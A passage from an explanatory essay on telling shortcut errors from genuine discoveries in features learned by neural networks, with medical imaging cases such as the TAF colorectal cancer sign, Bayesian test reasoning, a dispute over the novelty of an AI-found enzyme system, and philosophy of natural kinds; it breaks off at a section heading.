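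Testing on outside data is still uncommon in some fields. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review, found that only nine studies, or 27%, had tested their models on independent data. Eight of them used the same second dataset, which shares some research protocols with the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Even so, models consistently had lower AUCs on outside data.

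Researchers now have better tools for finding and removing shortcuts. *RoentMod* edits chest X-rays with a generative model, so researchers can run tests like the marker swap on a larger scale. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) searches a chest X-ray model for the components that read hospital codes stamped on images, and tests whether removing them helps or just makes the model worse.

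*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which a filter removed much of the information about the hospital from the output of UNI, a model for microscope images of tissue. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so most of the information about the hospital was unnecessary for that diagnosis. According to the same review, removing this information can also discard real medical information, because hospitals differ in how sick their patients are as well as in their equipment.

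## Which medical imaging features became new signs of disease?

The tumour adipose feature (TAF) is a pattern on microscope slides in which colorectal cancer cells lie close to fat. It has probably come closer to being a new medical sign than any other image feature that a neural network has helped to find. Researchers noticed it while studying a network that predicts survival. Two pathologists then learned to score it and found that patients who had a lot of it had worse survival. Other pathologists had meanwhile described a very similar sign without AI, which makes TAF more believable, though it also means the finding is less new.

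### How a survival model led to fat

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, wanted to predict which patients with stage II or III colorectal cancer would die of it. One network outlined the tumour on each slide, and a second gave the patient a risk score based on patches sampled from that region. Nobody told the second network which tissue patterns mattered. It learned only from the order in which patients died. For each death, training tried to increase

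exp(*f*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*f*ⱼ)

where *f*ᵢ is the risk score of the patient who died and the sum covers everyone still being followed at that moment, including that patient. The ratio is the model's probability that this patient would be the next to die. With three patients left and scores of 1, 0 and 0, it is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1 + 1), or about 58%, for the first.

All the slides came from the Medical University of Graz in Austria. The network's AUC for predicting death from the cancer within five years was modest, at 0.70 on 1,239 new patients and 0.69 on 738 more recent ones. Adding its risk score to a set of standard clinical variables raised their AUC by 0.055 in the first group and 0.038 in the second.

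To find out what the risk score depended on, the researchers measured how much of its variation other variables could explain. The clinical variables, including tumour grade, depth of invasion and spread to lymph nodes, explained only 18%. The researchers also sorted the patches into 200 clusters, using a separate network that measures how similar two images look. The amounts of each cluster in a patient's slides explained 73% of the variation in the first group and 80% in the second. Ten clusters alone explained about 60%.

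The comparison between 18% and 73–80% unfairly favors the clusters, because there were far more of them and they came from the same slides as the risk score, unlike a patient's age. Pathologists described one of the ten main clusters as partly "out of focus regions", so some of the explained variation may come from how technicians prepared or scanned the slides. The clusters show what the risk score varies with, but the researchers did not locate any of them inside the survival network.

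Patches in the cluster that became TAF had an average risk score of 2.76, while the next-highest cluster averaged 0.97. Patches showing cancer cells in blood or lymph vessels, a well-known sign of poor prognosis, averaged 1.03. The amount of TAF on its own predicted five-year survival with an AUC of 0.66 in the first group and 0.68 in the second, more recent group, where it did almost as well as the whole network.

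Cancer next to fat has often grown through the muscle of the bowel wall, so TAF might only have reflected depth of invasion, which doctors already record. Wulczyn and colleagues checked this by looking only at T3 tumours, which have all grown through the muscle, and found that patients with more TAF still did worse. T3 tumours vary in depth, so depth may still explain part of this link.

They also suggest that TAF may reflect obesity, an effect of fat cells on the cancer, or an irregular tumour edge. Pathologists already distinguish "infiltrative" from "pushing" edges, so if TAF reflects an irregular edge, it is partly a sign they already know.

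Five people easily learned to recognize TAF. They judged 200 patches, half of which contained it. The three non-pathologists got 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5% right, and the two pathologists got 87.0% and 90.5%. But a pathologist in a clinic has to search whole slides and decide how much TAF is enough to matter, which is harder than labelling a patch.

### Two pathologists and 258 patients

*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L’Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested that harder task at a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists studied example patches, practised on local cases, and then examined the slides of 258 patients under an ordinary microscope. They had no help from a network and did not know the patients' outcomes.

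The table gives hazard ratios, which compare each group's death rate with that of patients without TAF, after accounting for cancer stage. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Amount of TAF | Patients | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 1 | 1 |
| One area | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Several areas | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
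| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

The risk seems to rise only when TAF is widespread, although L'Imperio and colleagues describe it as depending on the amount of TAF. Within about eight years, 16 of the 63 patients with widespread TAF had died of the cancer (25%), compared with 20 of the other 195 (10%). Patients with one or several areas of TAF did no worse than patients with none, but those groups are too small to be sure.

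The main planned analysis was less convincing. It combined "several areas" with "widespread" and compared them with everyone else. The hazard ratio was 1.55 for death from any cause (1.07–2.25) and 1.86 for death from the cancer (0.95–3.62), which was not statistically significant. The researchers had chosen the sample size assuming a hazard ratio of 2.5, and only 36 patients were recorded as dying from the cancer, so the study could easily miss a smaller effect. Widespread TAF still predicted both outcomes after they adjusted for age, grade and other variables, though the result for death from the cancer was only just statistically significant.

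The two pathologists chose the same one of the four categories in 72% of cases and agreed on whether TAF was widespread in 90%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, since most cases don't have widespread TAF. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa for TAF was 0.69, which implies that chance would have produced about 68% agreement. Published kappas for spotting cancer in vessels on standard slides are lower, at 0.23–0.28, though pathologists use that sign routinely. The kappa for TAF may be higher than other pathologists would reach, because these two had trained and calibrated their scoring together.

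A shortcut based on one hospital's scanner would be very unlikely to pass this test, because the patients, hospital and country were all new and people did the scoring through microscopes. However, several members of the team that discovered TAF took part.

### The same sign, found without AI

German pathologists had independently defined a sign called SARIFA, short for Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas. A tumour has it if, at its advancing edge, a tumour gland or a group of at least five tumour cells touches fat cells, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue between them. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) compared the two signs, and its team included people who had worked on each.

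They reviewed patches from the original TAF paper. Of the 175 patches with TAF, 117 (67%) also showed SARIFA, including all 25 of the most typical ones. None of the 125 patches without TAF showed it. TAF is therefore the broader category. It includes SARIFA, tumours separated from the fat by a little tissue or mucus, and a few patches in which inflammation or nerve tissue merely resembles cancer.

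Direct contact with fat may be what matters for survival. Reitsam and colleagues examined 138 tumours without SARIFA from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research collection, and found TAF in 45 of them. Those 45 patients did not have significantly worse survival than the other 93, but the groups were small and overall survival tended to be worse with TAF (*p* = 0.22).

The Italian results fit this idea. Only widespread TAF predicted survival there, and 24% of patients had it. Reitsam and colleagues cite a SARIFA rate of 25% in colon cancer. The two signs may therefore appear in mostly the same tumours once pathologists ignore small amounts of TAF, but the similar percentages could also be a coincidence.

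Reitsam and colleagues then looked for a biological explanation in gene activity. Tumours with TAF had higher activity of *FABP4* and *CD36*, two genes involved in handling fat, and patients with high activity of either gene had worse survival on most measures. Of the genes that were more active with TAF or SARIFA, 32% were more active with both. The genes more active only with SARIFA included several involved in fat signalling, while those more active only with TAF did not point to any particular process.

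This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The measurements come from tissue samples that mix many kinds of cell. Fat cells make a lot of FABP4, so a sample containing more fat would show more of it even if the cancer cells made no more than usual. The two gene lists were also bound to be similar, because the researchers counted every tumour with SARIFA as having TAF. Measuring gene activity separately in the cancer cells that touch fat would be a much better test.

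Wulczyn and colleagues called TAF "potentially-novel", which was fair, since it was not part of standard grading. But pathologists found SARIFA, a narrower and probably better version, by looking at slides, so people could have found the idea without the network. Still, two groups arriving at nearly the same sign by different routes is good evidence that it is real. Reitsam and colleagues suggest using SARIFA to refine TAF, which would mean using the experts' category to correct the network's.

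### Knee pain that the standard grade missed

Doctors grade knee arthritis on X-rays using the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Their extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something inside the knee that the scale misses.

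In 2021, a US team trained a network to predict patients' reported pain, rather than the standard grade, from their X-rays. They tested it on 1,295 new patients, among whom Black patients scored 10.6 points worse on a pain scale than other patients. Adjusting for the standard grade reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. The network's score also accounted for more of the pain gaps by income (32%, against 16% for the grade) and by education (30% against 8%).

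The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Other networks have used the same collection to predict who avoids refried beans, which an X-ray should not reveal, so a shortcut is a real possibility here too. But the team found no sign that the score depended on one recruitment site, and the score still predicted pain within racial and income groups.

Those checks don't rule out a score that combines real knee damage with a trace of the patient's race, which networks can often detect in X-rays. The damage would let such a score predict pain within each group, and the race signal would make it seem to explain the difference in pain between groups.

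The team's best evidence that the network wasn't using race to predict pain comes from an experiment they ran for another reason. They retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the standard grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade. The team credits the more diverse data for this improvement, which may be right, but a race signal could also have contributed to it.

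The standard grade probably misses something in the knee, but nobody learned what, because the team could not tell which features the network used. The grade and other standard X-ray measurements explained 73% of the variation in the network's score, so most of that variation reflected things radiologists already measure. The rest could include an unknown sign of disease, but also noise and shortcuts the checks missed. The network's score explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade.

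### Teaching doctors to see sex in the retina

Networks can tell men from women in photographs of the retina, which surprised eye doctors. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reports an AUC of 0.93 on photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and an accuracy of 78.6% on photographs from a separate eye clinic. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* reports that heatmaps did not help explain how networks do this.

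In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, researchers used a neural network to find possible differences between male and female eyes, then checked them in new images. A conference summary of the same work, *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, reports that five of the nine possible differences were confirmed. Male eyes had longer blood vessels with more nodes and branches, more vessel coverage in the upper outer part of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc.

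If none of the nine differences were real and each test had a 5% false positive rate, fewer than one would pass on average, so five is a strong result. However, four of the five concern the extent of the blood vessels and may come from a single underlying difference. The check also shows only that the differences exist, not how much the network relied on them.

The researchers then trained 26 ophthalmologists to use these features. Before training, the doctors were no better at identifying patients' sex than chance, or than 31 people without their expertise. Afterwards they did much better, with an effect size of 2.63 standard deviations. This is stronger evidence of learning than the grandmasters' puzzle scores, partly because the doctors' answers were checked against the patients' recorded sex rather than a network's preferences.

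Identifying a patient's sex from a retinal photograph has little practical benefit, because sex is not a disease and a doctor can look it up. Some of the cues may not have been new. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, were already responding to an earlier paper by Yamashita and others on retinal cues that people could use to identify sex. The experiment contributes a way to turn a network's unexplained ability into something people can see.

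### Mammograms that looked normal

An interval cancer is a breast cancer that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after a negative screening result. In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024) reviewed 120 such cancers in Norway for which an AI program had given the earlier mammogram its highest risk score. The program had marked the right place in 93 of them (78%).

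Four radiologists then looked at the earlier mammograms again, this time knowing where the cancer had appeared.

| Radiologists' verdict on the earlier mammogram | AI marked the right place | AI marked the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious abnormality | 13 | 0 |
| Subtle finding that might not justify a recall | 12 | 1 |
| Vague finding, recall unlikely | 31 | 7 |
| Normal | 37 | 19 |

In the first row, the original readers missed a familiar sign. The 37 cases in the last row are better candidates for a sign that radiologists don't know. In 13 of them, though, the radiologists could see something at the site and judged it normal. In the other 24, the program marked the place where a cancer later appeared, but four radiologists who knew where to look saw nothing.

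Some of the 24 may be due to chance, since Koch and colleagues do not estimate how often a mark would land in the right place by luck. A screening mammogram shows each breast from two angles, and in 67 of the 93 correctly marked cases, the mark was right in only one view. The marks were right in both views for 79% of the cancers that radiologists had caught at screening.

High scores do help predict later cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found 38% of interval cancers among the 10% of mammograms with the highest scores, compared with the 10% expected by chance. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* found that 17 of 46 interval cancers had the top score on three-dimensional mammography, a similar share.

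But most women with high scores are not diagnosed with cancer at that screening or before the next one. Per 100,000 screens, Norway's programme has historically recorded about 560 cancers found at screening and 180 interval cancers, which are found between rounds. If 93% of the screening cancers and 38% of the interval cancers fall in the top 10% of scores, as in the Norwegian evaluation, the 10,000 highest-scoring mammograms would include about 520 screening cancers and 70 interval cancers. More than 9,400 would belong to women with neither. If radiologists cleared a woman with a high score, her chance of an interval cancer would therefore be roughly 1 in 140.

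The same problem affects claims that AI can find cancer years early. In *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader*, a program flagged earlier mammograms from 24 of 105 cancer patients, three of them six years before diagnosis. It flagged about 25% of the patients' earlier mammograms and 7% of those from women without cancer. The difference suggests that many of the flags were meaningful, but some, perhaps including those from six years before diagnosis, were probably ordinary false alarms.

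Results can also be much worse in unusual patients. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, the program located only 3 of 18 interval cancers in women with earlier breast surgery or metal clips left after a biopsy. Nine of these cancers were found with extra MRI scans, so they may have been especially hard to see on a mammogram.

### Unreported findings in CT scans

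*Glyph* searches for signs of disease that nobody chose in advance. It trained SAEs on networks' summaries of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory tests, which produced 4,285 features. Of these, 397 predicted at least one of 141 diseases that doctors first recorded one to four years later. In new patients, 69% of these links reappeared at the original hospital, 74% at a second hospital and 55% at the Mayo Clinic, where the test left out the laboratory features.

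A language model named each image feature by comparing the radiology reports of 20 patients in whom the feature was strongly active with those of 20 in whom it was not, then writing a description. It then used the description to sort the reports of 40 other patients into the same two groups. A feature counted as interpretable if the model sorted at least 75% of these reports correctly. Guessing would achieve this only once or twice in a thousand attempts. Of the image features that predicted disease, 52.5% passed.

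The other 47.5% are not necessarily new signs. A feature also fails if radiologists recognise the finding but don't write it down, if the SAE has mixed several findings together, or if the feature has no particular meaning. *Glyph* reports that radiologists who looked at the scans found identifiable meaning in "many" of these features, but gives no count.

Its clearest example is I76, which predicts later infections, including sepsis. Radiologists looked at the scans that activated it most and saw severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel. They know that finding well, and doctors had already linked bowel obstruction to infection. The reports did not mention it consistently, so I76 reflects a missing annotation.

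I87 is a stronger candidate for a new concept. It predicted 96 of the 141 diseases, across all 11 disease groups, and 52 of those links remained after adjustment for factors such as age, smoking and other features. Covering parts of the scans from 15 patients showed that I87 depended mainly on the liver, the spleen, the nearby veins and part of the small intestine. It was more active in patients whose gallbladder had been removed, but neither the surgery nor liver disease fully explained its predictions. *Glyph* suggests that I87 may be an unrecognised pattern of disease.

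I87 could also be a general marker of poor health, which would explain why it predicts so many unrelated illnesses. The automatic adjustment can miss important causes because it leaves out any variable too closely correlated with the feature under test. For instance, an enlarged spleen still predicted liver cancer after this adjustment, but the link weakened when the researchers deliberately adjusted for cirrhosis and other liver findings. They made similar targeted checks on I87, and many of its links persisted. They have not yet tested whether I87 reappears in an SAE trained from a different random start, and no radiologist has managed to describe what it looks like.

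## What evidence can tell an error from a discovery?

Calling I87, the CT pattern that no radiologist has managed to describe, a discovery means claiming that the model uses the feature, that the feature tracks something real, and that experts did not already know about it. Evidence for one of these claims may be worthless for the others. For example, a network may rely heavily on the colour of a clinic's lamp, which has nothing to do with disease, and the Nudix feature tracks a real motif that biologists named long ago.

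Whether the network uses a feature matters least when the question is about the world. A probe could find a real and unfamiliar pattern in activations that the network doesn't use, and the pattern would still be a discovery about biology or medicine, though it would be hard to justify crediting the network with the insight.

In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) call a model interpretable if people can follow its inner workings, and explainable if people can connect those workings to existing knowledge of the subject. They argue that a scientific discovery needs both, because without the connection a result is only "a contextless list of numbers, fits, and measurements". I87 is roughly at that stage, because nobody can yet connect it with anything radiologists know.

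### What each test can rule out

| Test | Claim | What it can rule out | Case where it did most to settle the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-weight control | Use | A by-product of the network's structure | ESM-2's single amino acid features, which also appeared in a scrambled network |
| Ablation | Use | Information the network carries but ignores | Enriched features in Pythia, of which 45% had the expected effect |
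| Outside data | Reality | A quirk of one dataset | COVID-19 networks, which lost half their predictive performance on Spanish images |
| Confounder matching | Reality | The confounders that researchers matched | The pneumonia network, whose advantage at its own hospitals almost vanished when their pneumonia rates were equal |
| Second database | Novelty | A claim to be first, if the label turns up there | The unlabelled Nudix protein, which InterPro records |
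| Teaching experts | Reality | A pattern that only the network can pick out | Sex in retinal photographs, which 26 ophthalmologists learned to recognise |
| Experiment | Reality | A correlation without a cause | None yet for an unlabelled protein feature |
| Later outcomes | Reality | A pattern with no bearing on health | Widespread TAF, which predicted deaths in Monza |

No test in the table can establish novelty. A second database can show that somebody already knew about a pattern, but an empty search shows only that nobody recorded it there. Tests of whether a pattern is real can also fail. Outside data can share the original confounder, as the two COVID-19 datasets shared differences in how patients were positioned, and researchers can match only the confounders they think of.

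The table omits heatmaps because they rarely rule anything out. In their paper on interpretation as evaluation, Lee and colleagues repeat an earlier criticism that heatmaps often describe a model's behaviour without providing a claim that a test could refute. "This feature marks a binding site" is a better claim because a laboratory could show that it is false.

### From 7% to 38%

Passing a good test can still leave a candidate more likely wrong than right. Take as a starting point the 22 likely phages among the 305 unlabelled regions that genomic models flagged, which gives a base rate of about 7%. Now invent a test that true discoveries pass 80% of the time and errors pass 10% of the time. The odds after a pass are

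(22 / 283) × (0.80 / 0.10) ≈ 0.62

and the probability is 0.62 / 1.62, or about 38%. Counting shows why it is so low. About 18 of the 22 genuine candidates pass, but so do about 28 of the 283 errors.

Passing a second independent test of the same quality multiplies the odds by eight again, to about 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. If a candidate is tested only once and fails, its probability drops below 2%.

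The base rate of new concepts matters as much as the test. The 22 regions were probably missing annotations, which are surely more common than new concepts. If only one candidate in 1,000 were a new concept, passing one test would raise the probability that a candidate is one to 0.8%, passing two independent tests would raise it to 6%, and passing three would raise it to 34%.

Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that an error that has passed one test is no more likely than any other error to pass the next. Tests that share data usually aren't independent. Suppose both tests of the bluish-spot feature use photographs from the clinic with the bluish lamp. If the lamp's light let an error pass one test, it will probably let it pass the other. If 90% of the errors that passed the first test also pass the second, and 95% of the true discoveries do,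 then passing the second test multiplies the odds of a discovery by only 0.95 / 0.90, which raises the probability from 38% to 40%.

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and judges whether one follows from the other. Lee and colleagues recount that popular datasets for this task contained giveaways, so models could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the sentences. A held-out test set from the same dataset would contain the same giveaways, so a model could pass it without judging how the sentences relate.

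### When several models agree

Fourteen models flagged the same stretch of DNA in *Gordonia iterans*, but they shouldn't be counted as fourteen independent tests, because several were evidently versions of the same network and their training data probably overlapped. Counting them that way, with each as good as the invented test, would multiply the odds by an absurd 8¹⁴, or about four trillion. The phage genes that reviewers found in the region are much better evidence than the number of models that flagged it.

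A pattern that appears in many models is unlikely to be an accident of one random start or one network design, but it may still come from a fault in the data they share. DeGrave and colleagues' simpler COVID-19 networks failed on outside images just as the larger ones did, and Go programs with quite different designs misjudged rings of stones. Agreement between models would be stronger evidence if they had learned from different hospitals' data or from different kinds of measurement.

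A high similarity score is also not enough to show that two models have learned the same feature. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* found the same problem with maps between Pythia language models as with its ESM-2 maps. The usual descriptive scores accepted 12 of 20 deliberately spoiled maps, while an intervention rejected them all.

### Planetary orbits without Newton's laws

Even a complete understanding of a network would settle only whether the network uses a feature. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, argue that this is a basic limit on using interpretability for science, because interpretability studies the model and not the world. Their starkest example comes from Vafa and colleagues, who trained networks on planetary orbits. The networks predicted the planets' paths accurately, but tests showed that they had consistently failed to learn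 Newtonian mechanics.

A planet follows nearly the same ellipse on every circuit, so a network can predict its next position by continuing the curve, without representing the masses and force that produce the orbit. Astronomers used Kepler's ellipses in much the same way for decades before Newton. A perfect interpretation of such a network would show how it continues curves but wouldn't reveal a law of gravity, because the network doesn't contain one.

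Posner and colleagues also give a biological example. In networks trained on the gene activity of single cells, researchers found circuits that reflected which genes tend to be active together, rather than which genes control which. Such networks also did no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of disturbing a cell's genes.

Posner and colleagues conclude that people can't simply extract explanations from a network after training, and that training itself has to encourage them. That seems too strong, because they accept that SAEs have recovered binding sites and structural motifs from ESM-2, and nobody built those facts about proteins into its training. Learning to predict does sometimes capture real structure, though not always. Looking inside the network can suggest which real structure to test for, but the test requires observations of the world.

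A feature can also be a discovery without explaining what it predicts. A falling barometer is useful because it warns of a storm, even though it doesn't cause one. TAF is currently a similar sign, since it predicts deaths from colorectal cancer but nobody has established why. A barometer differs from a shortcut because it works in every town.

### Blame the metric, distrust the model or doubt the theory

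Gambhir and colleagues imagine a program that searches for simple formulas and, given data on gravity, returns

*V*(*r*) = −*GMm*/*r* + *α*/*r*³

The first term is Newton's formula for the gravitational energy of two masses, *M* and *m*, a distance *r* apart, where *G* is the gravitational constant. The extra term, whose size *α* comes from the data, is not part of Newton's theory. Gambhir and colleagues ask how a physicist before the 1920s should have interpreted it. The physicist could blame the program's measure of simplicity, trust the program less because its answer is odd, or conclude that Newtonian gravity is incomplete.

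General relativity adds a term of this form to the equation for an orbit, so it would have been right to doubt Newton. But the formula alone couldn't have shown that. If the extra term disappeared under another reasonable measure of simplicity, it would probably be an artifact of the first measure. If the term made predictions worse for planets left out of the data, the program would deserve less trust. Even a term that passed both checks might have a more ordinary cause than a flaw in Newton's theory. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew of a real discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, and some thought an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, was causing it.

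When a learned feature matches no label, we face the same choice. The fault may lie in the metric (the SAE's sparsity penalty or the F1 score) or in the theory (the experts' list of categories).

Gambhir and colleagues reasonably say that people can trust a model more when it relies on the inputs specialists would expect. By that standard, however, every true discovery makes the model look less trustworthy. Their remedy includes deciding in advance how to respond to a surprise, which guards against confirmation bias, and testing how reliable the method is where the answers are already known.

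### Rediscovering known traits

Unknown traits have no established answers to check against, so Beattie and colleagues tested their SAE method on known traits. In this kind of test, called controlled rediscovery, researchers withhold what experts know and check whether the method still finds it.

They used two species of *Heliconius* butterfly that have evolved to look almost identical. Biologists have spent decades working out the small differences that separate them. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on a vision network's activations for 24,800 butterfly images, without telling the SAEs about any of these traits. They then took three pairs of lookalike subspecies and ranked the features by how well each one separated a pair:

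selectivity = 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

The AUC compares how strongly the feature responds to images of the two subspecies. A selectivity of 0 means the feature separates them no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

A butterfly expert on the team examined the top five features for each pair. Between 60% and 100% of them matched known traits, including the highest-ranked feature for every pair. Those highest-ranked features were the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of the rays on the hindwing, and the position of a red patch on the forewing. One feature also revealed a labelling error. Among the images labelled *Heliconius melpomene*, the one that ranked highest for that feature actually showed the other species, *Heliconius erato*.

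This is good evidence that the ranking finds traits worth an expert's time, but the success rate on known traits probably overstates how well it would find unknown ones. Experts have had decades to notice the conspicuous differences between these butterflies, so any they have missed are likely to be small or rare. In a similar test on fish, the method was worse at recovering body parts that took up little of the image data.

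Rediscovering known traits also provides no evidence about the features that don't match any. For at least one pair, two of the top five features matched no known trait. A new trait would be among features like these, but so would mistakes, and the test can't tell them apart.

Rediscovery estimates how often true patterns pass (80% in the odds calculation above), and deliberately empty candidates estimate how often errors pass (10%). Both estimates can be rough. None of the 16 empty features in the Pythia experiment passed, but with so few attempts the true pass rate could be as high as about 17%. At that rate, the 38% in the example falls to 27%. Real errors may also be more convincing than the empty candidates researchers construct. Neither test measures the base rate, which is usually the least certain number in the calculation.

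### Who knew about ART?

A 2026 dispute showed how hard it is to establish novelty even when a finding looks real. The finding came from a search by AI agents (copies of a model that work through a task on their own) rather than from a learned feature. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the company's model, Claude, had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

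*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent, reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, noticed a long run of evenly spaced repeats, somewhat like a CRISPR array. It compared the repeats with known systems and searched the literature before filing its report. Anthropic's team named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

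Learned features may have contributed to the agent's observation. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, attribute it to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Repeated DNA is a familiar category, but its combination with this enzyme and a partner gene looked new.

The array itself probably does something. Constantin reports that it produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In one phage, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. But nobody knows what the system does, and the team had not yet shown that the enzyme is active.

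The dispute began over whether the finding was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work described the same patterns and that "it is essentially the same finding," according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden* (2026) reports that he had worked on the system for four years.

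Mestre had kept dissertation drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. According to Recul, he does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he could not prove that it did. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. The New York Times reported Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them. Outsiders can't yet compare the two findings because Mestre's work is unpublished.

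The agent's literature search could not have found an unpublished dissertation. If Mestre is right, ART was new to the published record and to Anthropic's team, but not to every expert. A learned feature that matches nothing in any database may likewise already be recorded in a specialist's unpublished notes.

Mestre's claim also affects the evidence that ART is real. If his group and Claude reached the same finding independently, the finding is more likely to be real, though less likely to be new. If Claude's search drew on his work, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

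## Is there always a right answer?

Evidence can show whether a feature is an error or a discovery only if there is a fact about which it is. For some features, there may be no such fact until someone says what the category is for. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, and machine learning researchers have argued about a version of it since 2019, over images that fool neural networks.

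### Green and grue

*Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (Goodman, 1983), based on lectures from 1953, introduces the word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain time *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. If *t* is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But if we conclude that all emeralds are green, we should expect the first one examined after *t* to be green, and if we conclude that all emeralds are grue, we should expect it to be blue.

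A feature that detected grue things would therefore have a perfect F1 for "green" on all the emeralds in the world's collections. Holding some of them out as a test set wouldn't distinguish grue from green, because somebody has already examined those too.

Goodman argues that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time. He defines a second word, "bleen", as blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define our "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and bleen otherwise", and would think that ours was the odd word. As Goodman points out, past data contain endless patterns of this kind.

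The same problem can arise with prophages, the viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. Lindsey and colleagues point out that phage databases favour phages that infect common human pathogens. If all the labelled genomes came from those pathogens, the category "prophage in a pathogen, or genomic island in any other bacterium" would fit the labels as well as "prophage" does, but the two categories would classify a soil bacterium's DNA differently. Networks do learn categories like this. KataGo's way of judging whether a group of stones is alive worked in nearly all natural games but failed on groups that formed a ring.

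Goodman thought we prefer "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many past predictions. This counts against a newly discovered feature, which has no track record. But entrenchment matters only when two hypotheses conflict. A feature that divides prophages into finer groups needn't contradict anything biologists already predict, so the older category's entrenchment is no reason to reject it.

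*Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (Buckner, 2020) discusses a less arbitrary reason to trust familiar categories, proposed by the philosopher W. V. Quine. Evolution shaped our senses to detect features that helped our ancestors survive. This gives us some reason to trust our sense of colour, but much less reason to trust our first ideas about DNA, which our ancestors never saw. Quine himself expected mature sciences to stop relying on everyday judgements of similarity.

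### Clusters and purposes

The philosopher Richard Boyd looked for the difference in the world instead of in our habits. On his account, members of a kind share a cluster of properties, none strictly required, and some mechanism makes those properties occur together. For example, traces of metals such as chromium make emeralds green, and no known mechanism makes their colour depend on when someone examines them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts views like Boyd's with essentialism, which requires every member of a kind to have some defining property.

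Prophages fit this account well. A phage needs genes to build its head and tail and to burst the host cell, and one that loses them leaves few or no offspring, which keeps the cluster together. But once the phage's DNA is part of a bacterial genome, the bacterium can often live without those genes, so they decay. Phages also swap sections of DNA with one another and pick up pieces of their hosts' genomes. We should therefore expect some regions to be clear cases and others to be borderline, and there may be no right answer about whether a region with only one tail gene left is a prophage.

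Better detectors wouldn't necessarily make that boundary clearer. Reviewers found only a weak phage signal in ten of the unlabelled regions, even though at least ten of Lindsey and colleagues' models had flagged each one.

John Dupré went further than Boyd, with a view called promiscuous realism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* illustrates with psychiatric categories. Things resemble one another in many real ways, so several classifications can be equally real, and which one to use depends on what we want to do with it. Here are three purposes someone might have in scanning bacterial genomes, applied to the 305 unlabelled regions in that review:

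| Purpose | Regions that count as correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Find phages | 114 likely or possible phages | 37% |
| Track DNA that can move between bacteria | The same 114, plus 47 genomic islands and ICEs | 53% |
| Study past infections | The same 114, plus 113 with a weak phage signal | 74% |

The third row assumes that the weak signals come from decayed prophages. The models' output is the same in every row, but their precision doubles from the first row to the last.

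### A network trained on wrong labels

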